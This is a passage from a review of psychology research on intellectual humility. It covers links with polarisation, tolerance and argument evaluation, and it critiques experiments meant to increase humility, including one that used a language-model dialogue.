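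The accuracy ratings are evidence against the idea that humbler readers simply agree with whatever they read. Humbler readers rated the critical and balanced essays as more accurate, but not the essay that praised religion. Only 23 per cent of the sample disagreed with the essay praising religion, compared with 51 per cent for the critical one, so readers had less need to be charitable towards it. Moderation could still explain this pattern.

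Two studies of immigration tested whether humbler people respond to an argument they have read. In *Intellectual humility in the sociopolitical domain* (2020), Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman asked 587 American adults whether immigrants are more likely than the native-born to commit crimes, showed them an article from FactCheck.org and then asked again. They told some participants beforehand that they would have to write a defence of their own view. In that group, humbler people responded more to the facts, even though preparing a defence should encourage people to dismiss unwelcome evidence. But this difference did not appear across the whole sample, and a result found in only one condition needs replication.

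The 2021 study gave participants a three-sentence argument for letting undocumented immigrants who arrived as children stay in the country. Humility did not predict how far opinions moved overall. Among people who already agreed, humbler participants moved further towards the argument, while among those who disagreed, humbler participants moved less. Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman think this shows that humble people change their minds only when they think it is warranted, and so are not easy to manipulate. But myside bias would produce the same pattern, because people who have it are more easily persuaded by arguments for what they already believe. The interaction explained only 0.6 per cent of the variance, too little to support either interpretation strongly.

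### Warmth towards opponents

Leary's study using essays on religion gives better evidence that humbler readers judge people charitably than that they judge arguments charitably. Humbler readers rated the critic of religion as more competent, ethical and warm, but humility had no reliable link with ratings of the other two writers. The rating scales paired opposites such as "warm" and "cold", with the favourable word first on some and second on others, so a habit of ticking one end would largely cancel out. If humbler readers simply rated everyone kindly, they would have rated all three writers higher. The difference between essays explained about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings of competence and warmth, and 5 per cent for ethics. The analysis adjusted for readers' religiosity but not for how extreme or certain their views were, so humbler readers may have rated the critic higher because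 they disagreed with him less.

In another study, Leary's group asked 205 American adults about a candidate for Congress who had reversed his position on an environmental issue. The candidate said he had learnt more about the issue, while his opponent accused him of "flip-flopping" to get elected. Republicans who were more intellectually humble were more willing to vote for him (a regression slope of 1.26), less likely to think he was flip-flopping, and more inclined to call him ethical and warm. Among Democrats and independents, the slopes for voting were only 0.19 and 0.14, and neither differed reliably from zero. Average humility was about the same in all three groups. Across the whole sample, humbler participants were more willing to vote for the candidate and rated him as more competent, but only the link with competence was independent of party.

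Leary's group suggest that humility may make more difference among Republicans because they dislike changes of position more. Their data support this only weakly, since Republicans were slightly less willing than Democrats to vote for the candidate (3.8 against 4.2 out of 7, p = .10). The researchers had predicted an effect for everyone, but for most outcomes they found it only in a group of 67. Until another team repeats the study, it provides only weak evidence about Republicans, and even less about voters in general.

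In *Intellectual Humility and Perceptions of Political Opponents*, Stanley, Sinclair and Seli (2020) preregistered their plans and asked people about real opponents. In their first study, 443 Americans took a side on abortion, the concealed carrying of firearms or immigration, then rated how far they agreed that people on the other side were unintelligent, irrational or ignorant, and unethical, immoral or of bad character. People with higher intellectual humility agreed less with insults to their opponents' intellect (correlations of −.25 to −.37) and morals (−.24 to −.49). A tendency to agree with any statement cannot explain these negative correlations, because it would raise both the humility and insult scores.

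Humility was only weakly related to liking opponents, however. It correlated .18 with a favourable overall impression of opponents on abortion, and about .05 on the other two issues. Stanley and colleagues then repeated the study with less heated topics, such as standardised testing in schools. Across the two studies, humility was linked to withholding insults on five of six issues. In two further studies, humbler people were more willing to befriend opponents on all six.

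Emotional hostility between parties has attracted the most research. In *Intellectual humility and between-party animus*, Bowes, Blanchard and colleagues (2020) asked two online samples of 440 and 405 Americans how much anger, contempt, disgust and distress they felt when they imagined someone from the opposing party, and how upset they would be if a close relative married such a person. Each cell below gives the correlation in the first sample, then the second.

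| Humility measure | Hostility to an opponent | Hostility to a relative's marriage |
|---|---|---|
| General scale | −.25, −.22 | −.28, −.27 |
| Comprehensive scale, overall | −.28, −.33 | −.34, −.49 |
| Its openness-to-revision subscale | −.14, −.14 | −.18, −.24 |
| Specific scale, about politics | −.44, −.31 | −.39, −.31 |

By the field's benchmarks, most of these correlations are medium to large. The comprehensive scale may predict hostility well partly because its items cover whether disagreement feels like a personal attack, and people who feel attacked are likely to resent the other party. In most analyses, the general scale and openness to revision no longer predicted hostility once dogmatism was controlled for. Accepting that one may be wrong thus adds little to what a dogmatism questionnaire already measures. Nadelhoffer, Skorburg and colleagues, in *Partisanship, Humility, and Epistemic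 Polarization*, also found that general humility had little or no link with hostility in two online samples, whereas humility about politics, climate change or immigration had a clearer one.

In Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman's 2020 study, party membership predicted participants' feelings about the parties less strongly among humbler people, although Krumrei-Mancuso calls the effects small in Dolan's *New psychology research highlights the positive role intellectual humility could play* (2020). The study looks like an exception because humility had almost no direct link with those feelings. However, they were measured on an index that ran from warmth towards one party to warmth towards the other, so if humble Democrats and humble Republicans both move towards the middle, the movements cancel out.

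These results all rest on what people say about their feelings. Bowes and Tasimi (2025), in *How intellectual humility relates to political and religious polarization*, added a measure of behaviour. Their 473 American participants were Republicans or Democrats and Christians or atheists. Each chose easier or harder puzzles for a member of an opposing group to solve. Humbler participants showed less hostility in both their choices and their stated attitudes, and the pattern was similar for both parties and for Christians and atheists. According to Dolan (2025), in *Intellectual humility is linked to less political and religious polarization*, 76 per cent of the sample and most of the Republicans were Christian, so the study provided little evidence about groups such as Republican atheists.

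The German survey by Knöchelmann's team, a rare test outside the United States, matched the American results for humility about a specific issue but not for the comprehensive scale, on which higher scores were associated with slightly more polarisation. The German analysis controlled for several other traits, and Bowes and colleagues warn that such controls can change what a scale with several components measures. Political differences between the countries could also have affected the results. The American results therefore do not justify a general claim that higher scores on broad humility scales predict less political hostility.

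### Tolerating disliked groups

Political tolerance means granting civil liberties to people one opposes, even if one dislikes them. Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman measured it in two ways in their 2021 study. Humbler participants were much less willing to restrict the liberties of broad categories such as "people who disagree with me politically" (β = −.47, or 19 per cent of the variance after controls). In a better test of tolerance, each participant picked the group they disagreed with most from a list of 13, which included communists, white nationalists and religious fundamentalists. Humbler people were more willing to let that group make speeches, hold rallies and run for office, but the link was much weaker (β = .22, or 4 per cent). Krumrei-Mancuso and Newman point out that endorsing tolerance in general is easier than extending it to people whose ideas one finds repugnant.

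Humbler participants also placed more value on social equality (β = .44) and were less supportive of some groups dominating others (β = −.33). Both attitudes are close to left-wing values. The analysis controlled for party, but people in the same party differ in ideology, so part of the link may reflect political views rather than humility.

### Conviction and humility

Koetke and Schumann (2024), in *Is intellectual humility polarized too?*, pooled nine surveys with 3,248 participants to test whether humble people might be kinder to opponents merely because they care less or are less sure of their views. Humility was generally unrelated to the strength of political belief. In the eight surveys that used the general scale and asked how strongly people identified with their ideology, the link was negative but very weak, as Dolan (2025) reports in *People with strong political beliefs can still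 be intellectually humble, study finds*. The ninth used a broader scale and asked about certainty and moral conviction, and it found no significant link. Humbler people leaned slightly more liberal, so it is important to control for ideology as well as conviction.

When the questionnaire asks about politics directly, however, people who score higher in humility tend to be less certain of their political beliefs. In the two samples that Bowes and colleagues studied in 2020, the politics-specific scale correlated −.40 and −.37 with certainty. Some overlap is inevitable, since a person who says her political views may well be wrong is also saying that she is not certain of them. But the scale with the most consistent link to low hostility, in both Germany and America, is also the one that overlaps most with weak conviction.

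Weak conviction does not explain the whole link. The specific scale predicted less hostility even after Bowes and colleagues controlled for belief strength. In the study of parties and religious groups, humility on the comprehensive scale explained 3 to 5 per cent of the variance in polarisation beyond what belief strength explained. Controlling for belief strength may also hide part of humility's effect, because recognising their own fallibility may make people less certain and therefore less hostile. Surveys taken at a single time cannot show whether certainty is a rival explanation or part of how humility reduces hostility.

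Intellectual humility could also matter most among strong believers, by weakening the link between conviction and hostility. Bowes and colleagues tested 84 versions of this idea in 2020. Fifteen tests gave statistically significant results in the expected direction, but only two of those results appeared in both samples.

Finally, a correlation near zero can hide a curved relationship. If humility lies between arrogance and diffidence, it should be highest among people with moderately strong beliefs and lower at both extremes. In *Intellectual humility and belief extremity* (2025), Bowes and Tasimi tested for this pattern in data from more than 4,000 people. They found evidence for it in political beliefs, evidence against it in religious beliefs, and little evidence either way in irreligious beliefs. The pattern also varied among Leary's readers, where humbler people were less certain of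 their views about religion, but mainly if they were religious.

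## Experiments on raising or displaying intellectual humility

Surveys can't settle whether humility makes people fairer or better informed, but experiments can come closer. Researchers randomly assign people to an exercise, check that it made them humbler, and then look for a change in how they judge or behave. They need both measurements because an exercise might make people humbler without changing their behavior, or might change their behavior for another reason, such as by making them curious.

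Checking whether an experiment has raised people's humility is harder than it looks. For example, a student might read an article about why good thinkers admit mistakes, then minutes later answer a questionnaire about whether she accepts that her beliefs may be wrong. She can tell which answer the researchers hope for, and this may influence her response, which psychologists call a demand effect. She need not be lying, since the article may have reminded her of times she backed down. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because only the group that read the article received the hint. Researchers can reduce the effect by disguising the purpose of the study or by recording what people do instead of what they say about themselves.

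### Self-distancing

Self-distancing means thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his sister tends to dwell on his own grievance. Imagining the quarrel from across the room may help him notice her side and how little he knows about her reasons. In several short experiments, people who reflected on a conflict this way showed more humility than people who relived it through their own eyes.

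Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, tested whether practice at writing about oneself in the third person would carry over to new conflicts. For four weeks, 149 students and local residents in Canada kept a diary about each day's main social event. Roughly half wrote about themselves in the third person (for example, "Chris thinks"), and the rest wrote in the first person ("I think"). A week before the diary began and a week after it ended, everyone came to a laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter. Two raters who did not know each writer's group scored these texts for wise reasoning. They looked for intellectual humility, awareness that circumstances may change, attention to other people's perspectives, a search for compromise, and thought about how to resolve the conflict.

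Wise reasoning increased in the group that wrote in the third person. In a later week-long experiment with American and Canadian adults, it again increased more in people who wrote in the third person than in those who wrote in the first person or those who received no instruction about pronouns.

This result is better evidence than a questionnaire score, because participants could not raise their scores by choosing more flattering answers. They also weren't just continuing the exercise for the researchers' benefit, since nobody wrote in the third person during the laboratory sessions. But the result combines all five themes, so a participant who thinks harder about compromise can score higher without doubting himself any more than before. What people write about a quarrel may also differ from how they behave in the next one.

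### Explaining policies and reading about intelligence

People often believe they understand a policy until they have to explain it. In a typical experiment, participants rate how well they understand something like a carbon tax, explain step by step how it would work, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating tends to be lower. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported in 2013 that this exercise also made people's political positions less extreme, which would mean that recognising their ignorance makes people more moderate.

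That second result did not replicate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but they did not become more moderate. Participants rated both outcomes themselves, so a wish to please the researchers would probably have affected both. The failure also makes sense, since someone who supports a carbon tax because she thinks polluters should pay has no reason to abandon that belief when she finds she can't describe how the government would collect the tax.

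In 2018, Porter and Schumann, whose surveys linked humility to openness in imagined disagreements, also tried to raise humility experimentally. Participants read a short article that presented intelligence either as something people can develop or as largely fixed by their genes. An effect on humility is plausible, since admitting ignorance is easier for people who think they can learn than for those who see each mistake as a measure of their ability. Participants who read that intelligence can be developed reported more humility and, through it, more openness to opposing views. Both outcomes were self-reported, and the statistical evidence for the effect on humility was not very strong, with p = .04 when the researchers put back participants they had excluded.

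Two other short exercises showed promise. People who listed two things they did not know about a question became less confident in their answer, and people who read about the benefits of humility rated themselves as humbler. As of 2022, however, most experiments of this kind had used small or medium-sized samples and had not been replicated. Self-distancing was an exception, since it had worked in several studies. Asking people to explain policies was another. A close replication again found that this made people overestimate their understanding less, but did not find that it made their attitudes less extreme.

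### The 2025 tournament

In an intervention tournament, researchers randomly assign people to one of several techniques and compare the results on the same outcome. Larissa Knöchelmann and four colleagues ran one in Germany with 1,503 people and published it in 2025. Each technique was a conceptual replication, a new test of an earlier finding with different materials or measures. The outcome was how humble participants said they were about political topics.

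| Technique | Earlier result | Reliable rise in political humility |
|---|---|---|
| Growth mindset (intelligence can develop) | Higher self-reported humility | No |
| Self-distancing | Humbler reflection on personal conflicts | No |
| Explanatory depth (explaining how something works) | Lower ratings of one's own understanding | No |
| Listing unknowns | Less confidence in an answer | No |
| Information text on the benefits of humility | Higher self-reported humility | Yes |

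The four failures weaken the original findings to different degrees. They weaken the growth mindset finding most, because the earlier study had also used a humility questionnaire and had been about disagreement. Self-distancing had worked mainly on personal conflicts, so its failure here suggests that it does not extend to politics, at least when brief. That failure provides little evidence about the effects of a month of diary writing.

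The tournament could also have missed small effects. It had five training groups and more than one comparison group, and some people in the comparison groups read an apolitical text about architecture. If the groups were of equal size, each had at most about 215 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

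The successful text described the team's earlier finding that humility helps political exchange (Knöchelmann, 2025, *Democracy needs Humility*). People seem more willing to admit ignorance once they have learnt that doing so makes the other person more open to their view.

This technique is also the most exposed of the five to a demand effect, because participants read praise of humility and are then asked how humble they are. The team therefore repeated the experiment with more than 1,600 people and a cover story that gave participants another explanation for the study. Knöchelmann reports that the text still worked. It also made participants more likely to express humility when they wrote about their political opinions, as coded by an AI program. That result is harder to dismiss than a questionnaire score, although someone who has just read about the advantages of sounding humble might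 write that way for tactical reasons.

Raising people's humility with the text did not lead them to read more opinions opposed to their own or make them more willing to interact with people who disagreed with them. However, participants who rated themselves as humbler did read more opposing opinions, consistent with the usual correlation.

One explanation is that something else, such as curiosity, produces both humility and wide reading. Another is that humility rose too little to change reading detectably. If the text raised humility by 0.2 standard deviations, and a correlation of .20 between humility and reading were entirely causal, reading would increase by only 0.04 standard deviations. An increase that small would almost certainly go undetected even with 1,600 participants. Knöchelmann similarly concludes that future work should aim for larger effects, and suggests adding a film or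 a reflection task.

### Knowledge tests

Taking a test might make people humbler by showing them what they do not know. *Can reasoning make you humble?* (Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues, 2025) measured humility before and after short quizzes, using the six-item General Intellectual Humility Scale. In the first study, the average among 260 volunteers rose from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5. In the second, 828 Italian adults filled in the questionnaire, then returned two weeks later to take the quizzes and answer it again. Their average rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100.

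Both increases were statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 and 0.07 standard deviations. Neither study measured behaviour or had a control group, and people's answers can drift upwards simply because they complete the same questionnaire twice. Ruzzante and colleagues acknowledge that demand effects could explain the first result, which came from a single session. The two-week gap in the second study makes it harder for participants to remember their earlier answers, but they still took the quizzes in the same session as the final questionnaire.

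### A dialogue with a language model

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 American adults to a treatment or control group. Both groups had text conversations with GPT-4.1, a language model made by OpenAI. In three four-minute stages, the model helped the treatment group explain intellectual humility in their own words, apply it to given situations, and invent or recall situations of their own. It used a Socratic style, replying briefly and ending each turn with one open question. The control group talked with the model for a similar time about American healthcare, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

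On the same six-item scale, this time with seven-point answers, the treatment group's average score rose by 0.26 points and the control group's by 0.07, a difference of 0.19. The control group's conversations had nothing to do with humility, yet its score rose by about 0.10 standard deviations, similar to the gains after the knowledge tests. It is therefore hard to attribute much of those gains to the tests themselves.

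Mahjabin and Baten describe their effect as moderate, with a Hedges' g of 0.46. Hedges' g expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, so its size depends on which standard deviation is used. The figure of 0.46 matches dividing by the standard deviation of the changes in people's humility, which is about 0.40 points. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of humility at the start, 0.76 points, gives about 0.25. The conversation therefore raised the average participant's humility by about a quarter of the standard deviation between people.

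The change was also uneven. In the treatment group, 14.5 per cent of participants improved by more than measurement error would readily explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of controls. The groups still differed by 0.19 points (g = 0.41) at a two-week follow-up, for which 346 people had complete data. A passing mood would probably have faded by then. Few experiments in this field have checked whether their effects last.

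The main weakness is that the conversation taught the same habits that the questionnaire measured. The model was instructed to teach participants to notice gaps in their knowledge, to be open to views they disagree with, and to change their minds when the evidence is strong. Participants then reported whether they questioned their own opinions, saw value in different ones, and reconsidered their views in light of new evidence. A person who had spent twelve minutes explaining why these habits are good would know which answers were humble, and might still know two weeks later.

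Mahjabin and Baten defend using a questionnaire by arguing that humble-looking behaviour has many causes. Someone may be polite in a disagreement because she is humble or because she hates conflict. This is a serious problem for a survey, but a smaller one for a randomised experiment, where people who hate conflict should be about equally common in both groups. If the treatment group had gone on to read more opposing arguments, the conversation would probably have been the cause, even if it did not work entirely through humility. Because the trial did not measure behaviour of this kind, it shows only that a conversation can durably change how people describe themselves.

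### Programmes for students

Classroom teaching has had mixed results. At the end of a five-week philosophy course, undergraduates whose course had opened with a lesson on intellectual humility did not rate themselves as humbler than students without the lesson did, but their classmates rated them as humbler. The lesson may have changed their conduct while making them judge themselves more strictly, in which case self-ratings would miss the benefit. But the researchers did not assign students to the lesson at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

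The preprint *Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?* reports three main studies with 1,740 adolescents, and the results consistently contradicted the idea that dialogue increases humility. Two studies compared members of an extracurricular programme, built around respectful and supportive dialogue on ethical and political issues, with their peers over time. The third randomly assigned students to almost an hour of such dialogue. The researchers used self-reports, behavioural measures and analysis of what students wrote or said.

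This null result is more informative than most because several quite different measures are less likely to all miss a real change than a single poor questionnaire is. The preprint leaves open whether dialogue works for other topics or under particular conditions. Ethics and politics may be unusually hard because teenagers who defend a position in front of classmates are also protecting their reputation.

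*Motivating Open-Mindedness and Intellectual Humility in Adolescence*, a conference paper, reports a randomised field experiment with 392 high-school students. It tested a five-minute exercise that respected the students' autonomy, connected with their values and appealed to aims beyond their own interests. Compared with a control group, students who completed the exercise read more about the opposing view and showed more awareness of the limits of their own views. The exercise also had consistently larger effects than a brief informational one.

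That comparison is relevant to the German tournament, where giving people information raised their humility but did not increase their reading. Telling people that humility is useful may be less effective than giving them a reason to care about it. Still, the experiment does not show that humility caused the extra reading, because the appeal to students' values could have made them want to understand the other side and, separately, to acknowledge the limits of their own.

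### Effects that run through measured humility

Researchers often test whether humility explains an exercise's influence by estimating an indirect effect, the part of that influence that passes through humility. *Intellectual Humility Predicts Empathic Accuracy and Empathic Resilience* (2025) reports such an effect on empathic accuracy, which is how well a person judges what someone else is feeling. Humbler people were more accurate in studies of 212 and 112 participants, and in the first study the link was especially clear when they judged members of an outgroup. In a third study, of 209 people, an exercise increased state humility, which was associated with greater accuracy. The researchers report this indirect effect as evidence that humility improves accuracy.

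The indirect effect of the exercise on accuracy is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the amount by which the exercise raises humility and *b* is the difference in accuracy between people in the same group whose humility scores are one point apart. The total effect is *c* = *c′* + *ab*, where *c′* is the part that does not pass through measured humility.

Random assignment protects *a* and *c* from confounding because each compares groups formed by chance. Participants' levels of humility within each group were not randomly assigned, so *b* is a correlation like those in the surveys, and anything that makes people both humbler and more perceptive will inflate it.

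Suppose an exercise raises humility by half a point, and people who are one point humbler score four points better on a test of reading emotions. The indirect effect is two points. But suppose humbler people do better only because they are more attentive, and the exercise doesn't make anyone more attentive. The two groups then have the same average accuracy. In the equation, *c* is zero and *c′* is −2, yet the indirect effect is still two points and may be statistically significant. Better accuracy in the group that did the exercise would therefore be stronger evidence than any indirect effect, because it would at least show that the exercise helped, whether or not it did so by raising humility.

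Porter and Schumann's finding that growth mindset increased openness through humility has the same weakness. So does Grossmann and colleagues' explanation of their diary results, that writing in the third person made people's reasoning wiser by broadening their view of themselves. The gain in wise reasoning does not depend on that explanation, because it is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

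### Displaying humility to others

Some experiments try to change how much humility people express, whatever they privately think. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of ways to nudge people towards showing more humility in their posts. The trial found that this was possible across a range of contentious topics and need not reduce engagement. It measured behaviour, since the outcome was what people posted, but someone can add "I may be wrong" to a post without believing it.

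The largest set of experiments on how people respond to displays of intellectual humility concerns scientists. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) report five preregistered studies with 2,034 participants, covering medicine, psychology and climate science. The first was a survey, in which people who saw scientists as humbler also trusted them more. In the next three, the researchers described a scientist as either high or low in intellectual humility. Participants trusted the humble scientist more and were more inclined to believe the research. In one study they also expressed stronger intentions to follow the scientist's recommendations, and in another they did more to seek out information. All of these outcomes were self-reported except the information-seeking. The fifth study tested ways scientists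 could convey humility.

These experiments show how observers react to a humble scientist but leave open whether humility improves the scientist's work. Because they compare high with low humility, it is also unclear how much of the difference in trust is due to humility raising it and how much to arrogance lowering it. If arrogance accounts for most of the difference, a scientist who already seems reasonable would gain little trust by admitting more doubt. Impostors can also sound humble, so greater trust is good for the public only if the research deserves it.

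Humble opponents seem to benefit in a similar way. Knöchelmann describes four online experiments with 1,668 people in Germany, who met fictional characters through diary entries, social media profiles or imagined encounters. The researchers portrayed each character as more or less humble about a divisive issue, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Participants liked the humble characters more, expected a better conversation with them and were more interested in learning about them. Sometimes this interest appeared only when the participant was also humble, so displaying humility may have the least effect on the people who are hardest to reach. Here too, participants were reacting to invented people, and they did not take part in an actual argument.

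Showing humility may also hurt some people more than others. Knöchelmann notes that people expect more humility from those of lower status and judge them harshly when they don't show it. A teacher who admits to not knowing something may make it easier for the class to ask questions, while a pupil who does the same may get a worse mark. Koetke and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of appearing humble depended on a scientist's gender or race. But all their characters were scientists, whose profession gives them a reputation for knowledge that a pupil lacks.
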